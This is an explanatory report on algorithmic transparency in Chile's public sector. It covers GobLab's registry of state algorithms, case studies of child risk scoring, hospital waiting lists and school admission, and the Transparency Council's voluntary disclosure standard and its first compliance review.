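# Algorithmic transparency in Chile's public sector: GobLab's registry, the Transparency Council's standard and ChileCompra's AI purchasing rules

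## GobLab's registry of the algorithms used by the Chilean state

Algorithmic transparency means people can find out when a computer system takes part in a public decision, what data it uses and how it reaches a result. Public bodies in Chile use automated systems to place children in schools, order hospital waiting lists, check medical leave and score applications for housing subsidies, but no law requires them to give anyone a list of these systems. Most of what outsiders know comes from two institutions. One is GobLab, the public innovation laboratory of the School of Government at Universidad Adolfo Ibáñez (UAI), a private university. GobLab keeps an online registry called the Public Algorithms Repository. The other is the Transparency Council (CPLT), the autonomous state body that enforces the country's freedom-of-information law.

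The usual term in Chile is automated decision system, or SDA from the Spanish. The Transparency Council defined it in 2024, and *Informe nacional de Chile*, by the administrative law professors Arancibia Madriaga and González Espina, quotes the definition in full. An SDA is any technology, system or process that uses a computer system to assist or replace a decision by someone working in a public body, when that decision takes the form of an administrative act (a formal decision of a public authority, such as granting a subsidy). A program counts even if an official signs every decision, and even if it doesn't use artificial intelligence.

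The algorithms range from written rules to machine learning. Sercotec, the state agency for small businesses, uses a program to review applications to a grant contest named Reactívate. The program adds up a firm's annual sales and disqualifies the firm if they exceed the ceiling in the contest rules. It also checks that the firm has declared its VAT, awards points based on the percentage fall in sales, and ranks the applicants so that officials can set a cut-off. People wrote these rules and could apply them by hand. Fonasa, the public health insurer, uses a neural network, a program that learns patterns from past cases, to review medical leave certificates. It lets through those that look correctly issued and sends anomalous ones to a doctor. Both descriptions come from the annex to *Transparencia algorítmica en el sector público* (Garrido, Lapostol and Hermosilla, 2021), the survey that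 much of the later work relies on.

The Transparency Law, Law 20.285 of 2008, gives citizens two ways to get information. Under active transparency, a public body must publish certain information on its website without being asked, such as its powers, structure and spending. For the rest, anyone may file an access request, which the body must answer within a deadline, and the Council rules on refusals. The law covers administrative acts and the reasons and procedures behind them, unless an exception in the Constitution or the law itself applies. The experts whom Garrido and colleagues cite think the same rule should apply to algorithms that the state holds or pays for. In practice the law developed around documents, and in 2021 it contained nothing specific on SDAs. Citizens also have to know that a system exists before they can ask about it.

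### Seven requests and a survey

GobLab began by filing requests under the access to information law. In 2019 it asked about seven automated systems and received complete information on one, according to *Transparencia algorítmica y derecho de acceso a la información*, a set of slides by its director, Hermosilla. The sample is too small to show much about the state as a whole, but it shaped GobLab's next steps, because the laboratory concluded that requests took too many resources and brought too few answers.

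The registry grew out of a student's thesis, according to *Algorithmic Transparency in the Public Sector* (Arriagada and Garrido, 2024), a comparison of three registries for the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence. In 2020 an engineering student was looking for a thesis topic on data science and the common good, and GobLab's director, María Paz Hermosilla, took on the request. The registry was modelled on a New York University site that collected open data success stories. GobLab wanted to show officials what data science could do for them, and accountability became a second aim only later. The registry opened in 2021 with 25 algorithms, all from public sources.

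That same year, GobLab and the Council looked for the remaining systems. The Council sent an official letter to all 870 public bodies under its supervision, with a spreadsheet to fill in within ten days. The Council asked for each system's name, purpose and responsible unit, whether it used personal data and which, and what information about it was already public. Replying was voluntary. Between 15 January and 31 March 2021, 285 bodies, about a third of those asked, sent valid replies. Of these, 54 reported having such a system and the other 231 reported having none.

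The 54 institutions reported 219 systems. The researchers kept 92 and excluded patient record databases, online payment counters, open data portals and other software that only stores or displays information. Later accounts, including Arancibia Madriaga and González Espina's, cite 92 systems in 54 institutions, but 54 is the number of institutions before the exclusions. The 92 also include repeats, so the number of distinct systems is below 80. For example, eight municipal health bodies reported the same clinical software, Rayen, and five reported DART, a program that screens for eye disease in diabetics. Health made up 37 per cent of the list, compared with 13 per cent for economic affairs.

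The survey's two most widely cited findings are that about 77 per cent of the systems used personal data (78 per cent in Hermosilla's slides) and that, for about 80 per cent, the responsible body did not state on its own website that the system existed and what it was for.

One reason to doubt the count of 92 systems is that the sorting was uneven. The survey used a looser definition than the Council's later one, counting any system that acts with some autonomy and informs an official's decision. The annex therefore includes frost forecasts for farmers, a warning service for the flight of a wasp, and a kiosk that takes visitors' temperature at a town hall door. None of these clearly leads to an administrative act.

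The survey probably undercounts systems more than it overcounts them. Two thirds of the bodies never answered, and some of the "no" answers were wrong. The researchers ran a standard web search on every body that denied having a system and found contrary evidence for 14 of them. They sent this evidence to the 14 bodies, but none replied. Intelligence bodies admitted to using such systems but would not identify them, even on the survey's terms. The survey therefore gives only a minimum count, which is of little use for police and security work.

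Garrido and colleagues also checked 12 of the systems against 13 questions adapted from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, such as who built the system, what it cost, what its logic is and which groups it affects. The eye screening program had public information on 12 of the 13 questions, two housing subsidy systems on 5 each, and a program that booked appointments for foreign residents on 4. The researchers had picked only systems with some published information, so these scores make the state look more transparent than it is. The explanations they found were clear enough for a lay reader and infringed nobody's intellectual property, which undercuts a common excuse for secrecy.

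### How the repository works

To enter the registry, a system must make automated or semi-automated decisions, be in current use by a Chilean public institution, and be documented by at least one source from that institution. Research assistants, usually UAI postgraduates who stay three to six months, search press releases, social media, official websites and public tenders for candidates and draft a form for each one. An editorial committee of unpaid members meets monthly to accept candidates, reject them or keep them under observation. Systems under observation are those that a public body has announced but not yet put to use. The committee includes GobLab staff, outside researchers and officials from the Council and the Digital Government Secretariat. It has no written protocol for making decisions. One of the people who run the registry told Arriagada and Garrido that no member had ever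 been the only one to object.

Each entry has about 17 fields. They give the system's name, the institution and unit that use it, who carried it out, the region, its objective and a description. Others record whether it uses personal data, whether it counts as AI, when it started, whether it is still running, how it was funded, and links to the sources. The downloadable file adds the amount and currency. Entries omit the source code and often the technique of analysis. No field records whether a person controls the system and at what stage, although Arancibia Madriaga and González Espina note that the registry separates systems that inform a human decision from systems that decide alone.

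The count rose from 50 systems in 2021 to 75 in 2022, 101 in 2024 and 117 in December 2024, according to MinCiencia's *Traspaso de Gobierno 2022-2026*, the science ministry's handover document at the end of Gabriel Boric's presidency. The ministry gave no higher figure in 2026.

The rise in the registry's count from 50 to 117 may well reflect expanding use, as Arancibia Madriaga and González Espina infer, but the registry cannot show this, because its count also goes up when a student finds a system that has been running for years. The definition used affects the count just as much. Arancibia Madriaga and González Espina cite a count by CEPAL, the United Nations commission for Latin America, which covered only AI systems and put Chile at 45, second in the region after Colombia.

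Public bodies do not have to report to the registry, so it relies on what they choose to publish. Its third condition for entry excludes any system about which the institution has published nothing, and the survey found that this was usually the case. This probably explains why the registry listed 50 systems in the year when the survey found 92. A citizen therefore cannot tell from a system's absence from the registry whether it exists.

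Information on funding is also incomplete. GobLab had some for 43.6 per cent of the 117 systems and none for 36.8 per cent. Public bodies had built the remaining fifth themselves, but the registry doesn't show whether they set aside a budget. GobLab knew the amount in fewer than three in ten cases. Some of the missing amounts may well have gone through tenders or competitive public funds, in which case there should be a record of them.

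When maintaining the registry, the GobLab team puts looking for new systems ahead of updating old entries. Assistants have used different methods, and the team has had to correct entries that wrongly labelled a system as AI.

In the autumn of 2024, Arriagada and Garrido compared the Chilean registry with two state-run ones. One was the British government's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, under which disclosure is mandatory and ministries report on their tools every quarter. The officials responsible fill in a form of up to 72 fields, including risks and impact assessments. Yet the British register held only nine records at that point, against 101 in Chile. Legal, policy and press teams had to approve each record, which could take months, and the register's managers described the records as "communications products".

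The European Commission's Public Sector Tech Watch had 1,666 cases, but the people running it said their purpose was to spread ideas among administrations, not to provide transparency. One researcher who relied on it went to study an Italian anti-corruption tool and found that nobody had ever put it into use.

Neither the university's approach nor the state's is clearly better. Mandatory disclosure produces detailed information from the only people who know how a system works, but it is slow. An outside team can cover many systems quickly and without anyone's permission, but it cannot make anyone answer its questions. In all three cases, the readers were mostly researchers, journalists and officials. When someone from the hospital in Melipilla wanted a system like another hospital's, GobLab's team offered to put her in touch with the people who had made it.

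### Tools for the people who build the systems

GobLab's registry entries contain little detail, so it has tried to get the teams that build the algorithms to document and test their work. In 2022, it published a guide with the government's digital division on the ethical formulation of data science projects. The guide takes public teams through personal data, transparency, bias and legal risk at the planning stage.

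Two more tools followed in 2024, with funding from the national research agency. Ministerio de Hacienda's *Ministerios de Ciencia y Hacienda lanzan herramientas para un desarrollo responsable* describes their launch before about a hundred officials. The algorithmic transparency card is a questionnaire of 44 questions in nine sections that produces a PDF describing the system. Since the team behind the system fills it in, the card can include information that a student would not find in a press release. The card also serves as internal documentation, so the public body decides whether outsiders can see it.

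The bias measurement tool looks for discriminatory effects in predictive models. The set now also includes an algorithmic impact assessment for anticipating harm to rights. All the tools are free, open source and in Spanish, and using them is voluntary. At the launch, the science minister, Aisén Etcheverry, told officials that two bills then in Congress, on personal data and on AI, would turn these ethical demands into legal ones. The data bill became Law 21.719, which takes effect in December 2026 and includes a right to an explanation of automated decisions, with some reservations for public bodies. The AI bill had not yet become law when Arancibia Madriaga and González Espina wrote.

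### The pension institute's model

The Instituto de Previsión Social (IPS), which pays state pensions, is one of the bodies that have tried GobLab's tools on a working system. Some people entitled to the Universal Guaranteed Pension, the state pension for most Chileans over 65, never collect it. IPS's No Cobros ("uncollected payments") project uses a neural network to predict which pensioners will fail to collect.

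The system has lower stakes than one that grants or refuses a benefit, because the people it scores already have the pension. According to MinCiencia, IPS has used GobLab's tools on systems that manage benefits and send early alerts to beneficiaries, so a high score should lead to a warning that money is waiting. On a strict reading, the model may not be an SDA in the Council's sense, since a reminder is hardly an administrative act. It can still produce unfair results. A pensioner who is wrongly flagged gets an unnecessary call, but one the model wrongly misses gets no alert and may have needed it most.

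That asymmetry tells a tester what to measure. Take all the pensioners in a group who did in fact leave their money uncollected, and ask what share of them the model failed to flag:

miss rate = (uncollected payments the model did not predict) ÷ (all uncollected payments in the group)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 women and 1,000 men fail to collect, and that the model misses 200 of the women and 400 of the men. The miss rates are 20 and 40 per cent, so men go without the alert twice as often. A tester can also compare the groups on false alarms, or on the share of flagged people who really would not have collected. When one group fails to collect more often than another, an imperfect model generally cannot be equal on all three measures, so somebody has to choose which kind of error matters most. For a reminder service, the miss rate is the best measure to use.

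At the 2024 launch, José Francisco Silva, the head of No Cobros at IPS, said his team had worked with UAI in several rounds to measure whether the model was biased. The finance ministry's account mentions this work but does not give the groups compared, the measure used or the outcome. MinCiencia's handover document calls IPS one of the most cited examples of the tools in practice, but it gives no result either.

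The case also shows how quickly a survey becomes outdated. In 2021, before the universal pension existed, IPS declared one system, a program that sorts its own personnel files.

### Whether GobLab is independent

GobLab now has many roles in a small field. With its committee, it decides which state systems appear in the registry. It wrote the Recommendations of 2024, a non-binding transparency standard, with the Transparency Council. It also contributed to the government circular on AI use in the public sector, and ChileCompra, the purchasing agency, used GobLab's criteria in its standard bidding terms for AI projects. GobLab makes tools for testing systems and has used them with the bodies that own the systems, including IPS.

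State bodies are also involved in the project. MinCiencia sponsors it, has had seats on its steering and editorial committees, and backed its nomination for a UNESCO prize. The Council is also on the editorial committee and runs automated systems of its own. In the 2021 survey, it declared one that pre-screens complaints and another that calculates its analysts' variable pay.

Some of the research on GobLab comes from GobLab itself. Romina Garrido, who was its deputy director when the Transparency Council issued its standard, co-wrote both the survey and the comparison with the British and European registers.

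None of this shows that anyone has kept a system off the list or toned down an entry. GobLab and the Council published the 80 per cent figure and the 14 bodies that would not answer, in a survey that would not have happened without the Council's official backing. Arriagada and Garrido also openly describe improvised categories and mislabelled entries. People running a captured registry would have played these things down. But GobLab does have a reason not to embarrass public bodies, because it needs them to volunteer for its pilots. It also has to find new money every year, mostly from training and consulting, to keep the registry running. The missing IPS result is the kind of omission these pressures could produce, though it is equally consistent with a press office finding the number uninteresting.

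GobLab presents its closeness to the Council as a strength. When the standard came out, Garrido told Mediabanco, a Chilean news outlet, that it was the result of two years of joint work with the Council, and cited the many public bodies involved as proof of a broad consensus. In a text for OECD OPSI, the OECD's observatory of public sector innovation, the university and the Council argue that they joined forces because reflection on unwanted effects matters most where the state provides the service. This explains the partnership but doesn't quite answer the objection, which is about who checks the partners.

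One of the people who run the registry told Arriagada and Garrido that it does not achieve accountability on its own. Citizens can learn from it that a system exists, and can then file an access request or challenge a decision. This is a fair defence of the registry's own entries, since each one links to its sources and anybody can check it. But outsiders cannot check a bias test done in partnership with the body that owns the model until the partners publish the numbers.

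## Three systems that affect people: child risk scores, hospital waiting lists and school places

Outsiders who want more detail than GobLab's registry gives on how a system scores or ranks people have mostly had to file access requests. Those requests have had very uneven results for three systems that matter a good deal to families and patients.

### The Childhood Alert System

The Childhood Alert System (Sistema Alerta Niñez) estimates how likely a child is to suffer a violation of rights. The Undersecretariat for Social Evaluation, part of the Ministry of Social Development and Family, developed and maintains it. The system uses records about children and their families from several state databases to give each child a score, or "risk index". Local childhood offices at municipal level use the scores to decide which cases to take first, so that they can step in early.

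The fullest account comes from Valderrama (2021), in *Sistema Alerta Niñez y la predicción del riesgo de vulneración de derechos*, a study for the digital rights group Derechos Digitales. Key ministry officials refused to be interviewed, so Valderrama worked from tenders, technical proposals, purchase orders and the answer to an access request. In the project's first phase, academics from Chile and New Zealand took part in the design, and the aim was prediction. In the second, the ministry piloted the system in the local offices and expected less of it. The ministry now stressed its use for registering and following up cases, and presented the score as a complement to what each office learned in its own district.

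Valderrama's most serious doubt is about what the model predicts. No database records every violation of a child's rights, so the designers have to use a recorded event as a proxy for the harm. Valderrama could not establish how the ministry chose this event, or how it fitted the work of the local offices.

The choice matters because some families appear in state records far more than others. Suppose, hypothetically, that a poor district and a rich one have the same number of children, and that 100 children in each are in danger. The authorities have recorded 60 of them in the poor district and 20 in the rich one. A model that matches the records perfectly will rate the average risk in the poor district three times as high, although the danger is the same. Valderrama found a marked socioeconomic gradient in both the events to be predicted and the predictions, with children from poorer homes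 overrepresented. Poverty may raise some of these risks, so the gradient alone doesn't prove the model wrong. Outsiders would need error rates for each group to tell whether it is, and in 2021 there was no public documentation on how the current models performed.

Other criticisms concern the ministry's approach. It planned the system before working out the institutions around it. The tender was geared to a single bidder and set no ethics or transparency criteria for proposals. Officials called the product a "targeting" instrument, which made it harder for families to know that they were consenting to a predictive model. The system can also lead the state to approach families that never asked for help, which Valderrama warns they may find intrusive.

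Judging from its documents, the ministry's answer was that the score was one input among several and that the system was only a pilot. The first point has some force, because a caseworker who knows the family can overrule the score. It is weaker for the children ranked lowest, whom a caseworker may never visit. The second point explains why there was little documentation at the start, but the pilot already involved real children.

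One citizen got further with an access request. The Chilean news outlet Puranoticia reports in *Consejo para la Transparencia alerta sobre la IA y los algoritmos* (2026) that the Council partly upheld the request and ordered the undersecretariat to hand over the 125 statistical variables behind the score. The article, dated 19 November 2026, does not give the date of the decision, the arguments or what the undersecretariat could withhold.

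With the list of variables, a critic can check whether the score uses, say, a family's income or district. The list doesn't show how much each variable counts, and two models with the same 125 variables can rank the same children in opposite orders. To recompute a score, a critic would also need the weights or the trained model. To judge whether the score is any good, they would need to know which event it predicts and how often it is wrong. A parent who has only the list can look for mistakes in a child's records, but can't tell whether a mistake changed the score.

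It is unclear how widely the offices use the score in 2026. In September 2025 the undersecretariat's web page on its algorithms listed two systems, both related to classifying households by socioeconomic status, according to the Consejo para la Transparencia's first compliance review, *Evaluación Transparencia Algorítmica* (2026). The Childhood Alert System was not listed. The ministry may have retired it or moved it to another office, or officials may think that a score that only ranks cases falls outside the definition of an SDA.

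The regulations suggest that a system of this kind is still in use. A text in the Diario Oficial (2026), the official gazette, cites a decree on a "targeting instrument" for preventing violations of children's rights and detecting the risk of them early, which fits the Childhood Alert System. The offices also have more reason to rely on a ranking than they did in 2021. Demand on them rose by 42 per cent in a year, according to CNN Chile's *Gobierno presentó el “Plan Chile Cuida a los Niños”* (2026), a report on President José Antonio Kast's child protection plan for 2026 to 2030.

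### Ranking patients on the waiting list

Chilean law guarantees treatment within a set time for 87 health problems, under a scheme called Explicit Health Guarantees (GES). Patients with other conditions, known as non-GES patients, have no such guarantee and can wait for more than a year. In 2017 the Health Ministry convened a medical commission to investigate the deaths of people who had been waiting for treatment. The ministry's planners used the commission's advice and an analysis of the deaths to propose a model that would rank non-GES patients by risk.

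Contreras Vásquez and Soto Maturana (2025), in *Transparencia algorítmica y sistema de decisiones automatizadas en salud*, list the eight criteria:

- diagnosis, with priority for malignant tumours, liver disease, cardiovascular disease and self-inflicted injuries
- age and sex, in ranges that depend on the disease
- chronic conditions such as diabetes, hypertension or heart failure
- number of earlier stays in hospital
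- number of referrals on the non-GES list
- whether the patient also has a GES condition
- use of three or more medicines
- time already spent waiting

The program turned these into a score that ranked patients, with the highest scores at the top of the list. Doctors who set priorities could see the list on a dashboard in Sigte, the ministry's software for managing waiting times. Some of the criteria are open to dispute. For malignant tumours, for instance, the model favoured patients aged 20 to 45, and a 60-year-old with cancer might well ask why. Patients also cannot work out how a year's wait compares with an extra diagnosis unless they have the weights, which Contreras and Soto's account does not include.

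In February 2019 the ministry announced the system to the health network by video conference and named four regional health services that would use the algorithm. It promised to make the information available nationwide within months, but never did. GobLab's registry lists the system as in use since the day of the announcement. The registry's annual report of March 2025 covers 127 algorithms, ten more than the science ministry's figure for the previous December. This system is one of the 29 in health.

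Contreras and Soto wanted to find out whether the model was an automated decision system and how transparent the ministry had been about it. They compared three public documents from 2018 and 2019 with the ministry's answers to access requests, then checked the facts against the data protection law. The Undersecretariat for Healthcare Networks, the part of the ministry that oversees hospitals, gave the decisive answer in November 2023. It said that it no longer used an algorithm "of the mathematical type" and could not supply information that did not exist. It had tried the model for less than a year, from late 2018 to late 2019, and the health services had never been obliged to follow it.

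The two lawyers conclude that the system was a pilot, closer to a software test than to a working service, and that GobLab should mark it as no longer in use. They rely mostly on the ministry's own account. No published evaluation shows how many patients the model ranked, or whether anyone had an operation earlier or later because of it. According to the ministry's report for 2018, the average wait for surgery fell from 483 to 385 days between March and December, but if the undersecretariat's dates are correct, the algorithm was introduced too late to explain much of that drop.

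The ministry says health professionals now set the priorities. They check each referral when it arrives, and a specialist checks it again in the consulting room. Since 2021, the ministry has also computerised some of the criteria they apply. Contreras and Soto do not consider this an automated decision system, because people make the decision. But they class the pilot as semi-automated, even though doctors made the decision then too. The difference must therefore lie in how much of the ranking the software does, and patients cannot see that.

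The Council's definition also covers software that only assists an official, so it is harder to argue that the current arrangement falls outside it. Software that sorts patients by fixed criteria clearly helps the person who draws up the list. Lawyers could still disagree about whether a place on a waiting list is an administrative act.

The answers the Council received in 2025 may be accurate but not very informative. It asked both health undersecretariats, Healthcare Networks and Public Health, about the non-GES algorithm by name. It also asked about a remote triage system for primary care and a risk calculation in Rayen, the clinical software that municipal health bodies use. Both answered that they had no SDA, and each passed at least part of the request to the other. For the non-GES model, that answer is true if the pilot ended in 2019. For Rayen, the ministry may regard the software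 as the municipalities' responsibility. Hospital del Salvador, in Santiago, also told the Council that "Laura", which manages its waiting lists, was not an SDA. Each body decides for itself whether its software fits the definition, and if it decides that the software doesn't, it has nothing further to disclose.

### Assigning school places

The School Inclusion Law (Law 20.845) created a single admission system for all schools that receive state funding. Families apply online and list schools in order of preference. If a school has room for all its applicants, it admits them all. If it doesn't, children with a legal priority, such as siblings of current pupils, come first, and a lottery orders the rest. Each child gets a random number for each course they apply to.

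A computer then matches children to places by a method that economists call deferred acceptance. It works like this:

1. Each child applies to the first school on the family's list.
2. Each school provisionally keeps the applicants who rank highest by priority and then by lottery number, up to the number of places, and rejects the others.
3. Each rejected child applies to the next school on the list. That school compares the newcomers with the children it is already holding, and may drop one of those to make room.
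4. The rounds continue until no rejected child has a school left to try. Only then do the places become final.

Take two invented schools, Andes with two places and Bosque with one, and four children. Ana, Bruno and Carla all prefer Andes to Bosque. Diego prefers Bosque, but has a sister at Andes. After the priorities and the lottery, the schools rank the children as follows:

| School | Places | Order of the children |
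|---|---|---|
| Andes | 2 | Diego (sister at the school), Bruno, Carla, Ana |
| Bosque | 1 | Ana, Diego, Carla, Bruno |

In the first round Andes keeps Bruno and Carla and rejects Ana, while Bosque keeps Diego. Ana now tries Bosque, where her number is better than Diego's, so Diego loses his place. He applies to Andes, where he has priority over everyone else because of his sister, so Andes drops Carla. Carla tries Bosque, but Ana has the better number. Diego and Bruno end up at Andes, Ana ends up at Bosque, and Carla has no place.

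If Ana's and Diego's numbers at Bosque were swapped and nothing else changed, Diego would keep his first choice, Ana would get no place, and Carla would get her first choice, Andes. Carla's own numbers would be the same, so her parents could know every number she drew and still not understand why she missed out on Andes before the swap, because that result depended on a draw between two other children at a school she didn't much want.

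Under this method, no child loses a place to someone who ranks lower at the same school, and in this basic version a family gains nothing by hiding its true favourite. The national system adds further rules, for example to keep siblings together when they apply at the same time.

Many of the complaints are about chance itself. Parents who lose the draw may feel that effort or distance from home should have counted, and publishing all the code would not satisfy them. Consejo para la Transparencia's examples of press criticism include a report in the newspaper *La Tercera* on an alternative without the lottery, which Congress had forced onto the agenda and which divided experts. An oversubscribed school has to turn some children away under any rule. Selecting by grades would favour children who already do well, and selecting by distance would favour families who can afford to live near a popular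 school. Choosing between these rules is a political decision that more transparency would not settle.

The Education Ministry has a weaker case against the separate complaint of secrecy. When the Council asked in 2025 for a manual or for the criteria behind the algorithm, the undersecretariat replied that no such document existed. It had no evaluation or audit reports either, because work on the algorithm under a contract with the University of Chile was still in progress. The first answer is hard to take literally, since the law sets out the priorities and somebody had to turn them into instructions for a computer. Officials may have meant that nobody had written a separate manual. Radio Nuevo Mundo's *Consejo para la Transparencia lanza guía para fortalecer la transparencia* (2025) notes that the Council's guide for public bodies gives school admission as an example of an SDA in operation.

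It is also relatively easy for a public body to prove that it ran a lottery honestly. Programs generate random numbers from a starting value called a seed. If the ministry published its code and publicly set the seed before the draw, for instance by using a national lottery result, an auditor with access to the applications could reproduce the school assignments. Families could separately check that the ministry had recorded their priorities correctly.

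### What an affected person can demand

Law 21.719, the data protection reform published on 13 December 2024, was due to take effect on 1 December 2026. That is too recent for courts or the new data protection agency to have settled how it applies to the state. The law adds an article 8 bis to the older data protection law. This article lets people object to decisions based on automated processing of their personal data, including profiling, and refuse to be subject to them, if the decisions have legal effects or affect them significantly.

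The three exceptions are when a contract requires the decision, when the person has expressly consented, and when a law provides for it with safeguards. Even then, whoever is responsible for the data must protect the person's right to an explanation, to human intervention, to give their point of view and to ask for a review. The European rule that served as a model covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Chile's legislators left that word out, so Contreras Vásquez and Soto Maturana read the article as still applying when an official signs the decision at the end.

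All three systems could come under such a rule. The two lawyers think it would have covered the waiting-list pilot. A child's risk score is a profile, and the rule might cover it if the score largely determined whether the state approached the family. School admission would probably fall under the exception for decisions that a law provides for, but Carla's parents could still demand an explanation and a review.

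However, Contreras and Soto argue that article 8 bis doesn't apply to public bodies. Article 21 lists the provisions that bind public bodies, and it includes articles 4 to 8, on people's rights over their data, but not 8 bis. It also subjects public bodies to the law's general principles. A court might derive a duty to explain from those, but that is much less certain than an explicit right. If the two lawyers are right, the legal duties that the science minister described to officials in 2024 fall mainly on private companies.

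People still have some rights against the state, under special conditions for public bodies. They can ask whether a body is processing their data, see the data, learn where it came from and what it is for, and have mistakes corrected. In an example the Council gave, according to Puranoticia, an income register doesn't yet show that a parent has lost a job, so the family gets the wrong score for a subsidy. The family could have the register corrected, but it would first have to realise that this entry had caused the wrong score. Under the Council's non-binding 2024 Recommendations, public bodies should tell people about rights very similar to those in article 8 bis.

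The duties that do apply will still require work. In *Los desafíos para instituciones públicas con la entrada en vigor*, Achá Álvarez describes the new requirements as a significant challenge for public institutions. She heads the social information division at the Ministry of Social Development, whose systems score households and children.

The Transparency Law is still the better tool for finding out how a system works in general, and an access request led to the order on the 125 variables. The process can be slow, though. The Council's president, María Jaraquemada, says an explanation has to arrive in time for the family to act on it. Contreras and Soto filed their request about the waiting list on 2 September 2023 and received an answer on 22 November, more than eleven weeks later.

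## The Transparency Council's standard and how far public bodies follow it

With its standard on algorithmic transparency, the Council wants public bodies to publish much of the information that people now have to request.

The Council first meant to make this compulsory. In *Chile's road to algorithmic transparency*, a 2023 guest post for the OECD, the Council and Universidad Adolfo Ibáñez announced a "general instruction", a type of rule that binds every body under the Transparency Law. It would have required more than a thousand bodies to report the algorithms they used to serve the public. Officials and civil society groups discussed the draft and took part in a pilot, which tested whether bodies could collect the information and whether readers found it useful. The partners adjusted the text, planned a public consultation and expected to issue the instruction that year.

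Instead, on 1 August 2024 the Council's board unanimously approved a set of Recommendations, which appeared in the official gazette on 30 August as Exempt Resolution 372. The Recommendations keep all the main fields from the 2023 plan but make them optional. Neither the resolution's preamble nor the announcement in Mediabanco (2024) explains the change.

The nearest thing to an explanation came a year later in *Algoritmos en el Estado*, a newspaper-style column that González Bañados (2025) wrote as the Council's president. She argued that institutions differ too much in capacity for rigid rules, which could end up as declarations that nobody can fulfil. Politics may also have influenced the board, though this is only a guess. By late 2023 Congress had proposals before it to send the Council's general instructions for prior legal review and to suspend any that had come into force shortly before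 a planned reform of the Transparency Law, so a new instruction might not have lasted long.

### What the standard asks for

The Council's resolution (Consejo para la Transparencia, 2024) excludes software that only stores data, web hosting, spreadsheets and firewalls. It also excludes any system still in development or on trial. This second exclusion is generous, because the child risk score and the waiting-list model both ranked real people while they were pilots. A ministry could have fully followed the Recommendations without telling any of those people.

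A system needs a website entry if it affects people's fundamental rights or their access to services and benefits. The Council's examples include programs that filter subsidy applications, order waiting lists, assign schools, estimate a child's risk, identify people in public spaces or decide which businesses to inspect. In its 2025 guide to the Recommendations, the Council adds that public bodies can leave out systems that affect only their own staff.

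Bodies should write in plain language and use videos, charts or questions and answers where these help. They should disclose when people are talking to a chatbot. If a system is a "black box", whose results even its makers cannot fully explain, the body should say why it can't give the information and share whatever else it knows, such as the system's purpose and whether it decides alone.

The Council's most demanding wording is on contracts, where it says bodies "must" publish all information on the contracting, design and development of a system. But in the same sentence it says they should do so under the generally applicable rules, which in the guide means at least the existing duty to publish purchases. A body could therefore comply by linking to the tender, without publishing any design documents.

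The guide's example of a properly published contract is the one for Laura, the waiting-list assistant that Hospital del Salvador doesn't count as an SDA. Anyone can find the tender through the hospital's transparency page.

### The website entry: the socioeconomic rating

The entry goes on the body's transparency website, under the heading "Algorithmic transparency". It has three sub-items, and the body should update it within the first ten working days of each month. The Undersecretariat for Social Evaluation has filled in all three for the socioeconomic rating in the Social Registry of Households. The state uses the rating to measure each household's situation, so that programmes with limited money or places can choose between applicants.

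Take an invented family that has missed out on a school grant and suspects the rating.

The first sub-item covers which systems the body uses. It has fields for the version and date, the owner of the software, any private supplier, and the channel for questions and complaints. The body should also say whether people can use that channel to object to an automated decision, get an explanation or ask for a human review. The family would find the rating listed by name, along with a second, complementary model and a special complaints channel for the Registry. The other two bodies with published systems offer only a general contact point.

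The second sub-item is where the body lists the services in which it uses the system, with a description of each, the unit in charge and the legal act that created the service. Twenty-one programmes use the rating, including school meals, a grant for indigenous pupils and the President of the Republic scholarship. This is probably the most useful part for the family, because it shows that they could lose other benefits too if the rating is wrong.

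In the third sub-item, on how the system works, the Council asks for the system's objective, logic and type of model, the effect of the main variables, and the circumstances that lead to a refusal. It also asks for the kinds of personal data the system uses, its training and test data, and the findings of any impact assessments. The undersecretariat states that the rating sorts people into categories and uses sensitive data, and links to its privacy policy.

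The family might still be unable to work out its own result. In its compliance review, the Consejo para la Transparencia recorded that the undersecretariat had published some information on how the rating works, but did not assess whether a lay reader could understand it. The standard has no field for source code or error rates.

In response to an access request, the undersecretariat also supplied the criteria behind the rating and said there had been a 2018 audit of the Registry and two implementation reports, from 2018 and 2025. It disclosed a cooperation agreement with the United Nations Development Programme to develop both models, although it had said in answer to another question that no third party took part in designing or operating them.

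### Grounds for refusing information

A body cannot refuse a request because its system is complicated. It needs one of the grounds in article 21 of the Transparency Law, and the Council's practice is to require proof of a specific harm that is present or probable. The Recommendations list four kinds of harm that a body should consider:

- damage to inspections or sanctions, if people learn how to avoid them
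- risks to the security or operation of computer systems
- exposure of personal data
- damage to a supplier's intellectual property

The Council applied this in a case where someone had asked the tax service which parameters made its algorithms treat a taxpayer as more likely to commit an offence, and under what circumstances analysis of mass data led to an inspection. The Council let the tax service keep the answers secret because disclosure would have harmed its inspections and the state's economic interests. In a case about the Childhood Alert System, apparently the one in which the 125 variables were released, the Council protected information that could have identified the children at highest risk.

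Even when a ground for withholding information applies, the body must release the parts of a document that the ground doesn't cover. For the website entry, the Council suggests trying a less detailed description before leaving anything out, and marking any omissions.

The inspection ground is the hardest to limit. A tax evader could use a program's parameters to escape notice, but honest people flagged by the program need the same information to defend themselves. Two bodies relied on this ground during the compliance review, both for systems that deal with medical leave. Fonasa withheld its internal documentation but sent a summary of how its system worked. The social security regulator, SUSESO, refused to supply a manual, saying disclosure would harm its supervision of maternity benefits. But the review's annex lists the manual for the maternity system as supplied and the one for medical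 leave complaints as refused, so SUSESO's reason doesn't seem to apply to the manual it withheld.

### The first compliance review

The Council began by asking bodies directly. On 31 March 2025 it wrote to 1,254 of them about their automated systems, and 20 bodies in the central administration replied that they had some. Its inspectors then used these replies, official websites and GobLab's registry to choose 18 central bodies that appeared to use such systems for services or benefits. On 16 September an inspector posing as an ordinary citizen sent each of them an access request. It asked for six things:

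- the manual or criteria for setting priorities
- whether a third party had helped design or run the system
- any cooperation agreement
- reports on progress, results or audits
- confidentiality clauses
- rules for handling personal data

Between 22 and 30 September the inspectors also checked the websites of the bodies that had opened the new entry.

Most of the requests named the system, which made them easier to answer than a request from someone who only suspects that a decision involved a computer.

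Ten of the 18 bodies reported a total of 14 systems, though the one at the Undersecretariat for Transport was no longer in use. Four others said they had none, two said that what the inspectors had asked about was not an SDA, and one said it had stopped using its system. The agricultural development agency, INDAP, was still reviewing its software to find out whether any of it counted as an SDA.

The denials are as hard to assess as those of the health bodies. When asked about automatic applications for a middle-class housing subsidy and the selection of people for rent support, the housing undersecretariat said it had no SDA. The inspectors recorded the answers without investigating them, so more than ten bodies could have systems.

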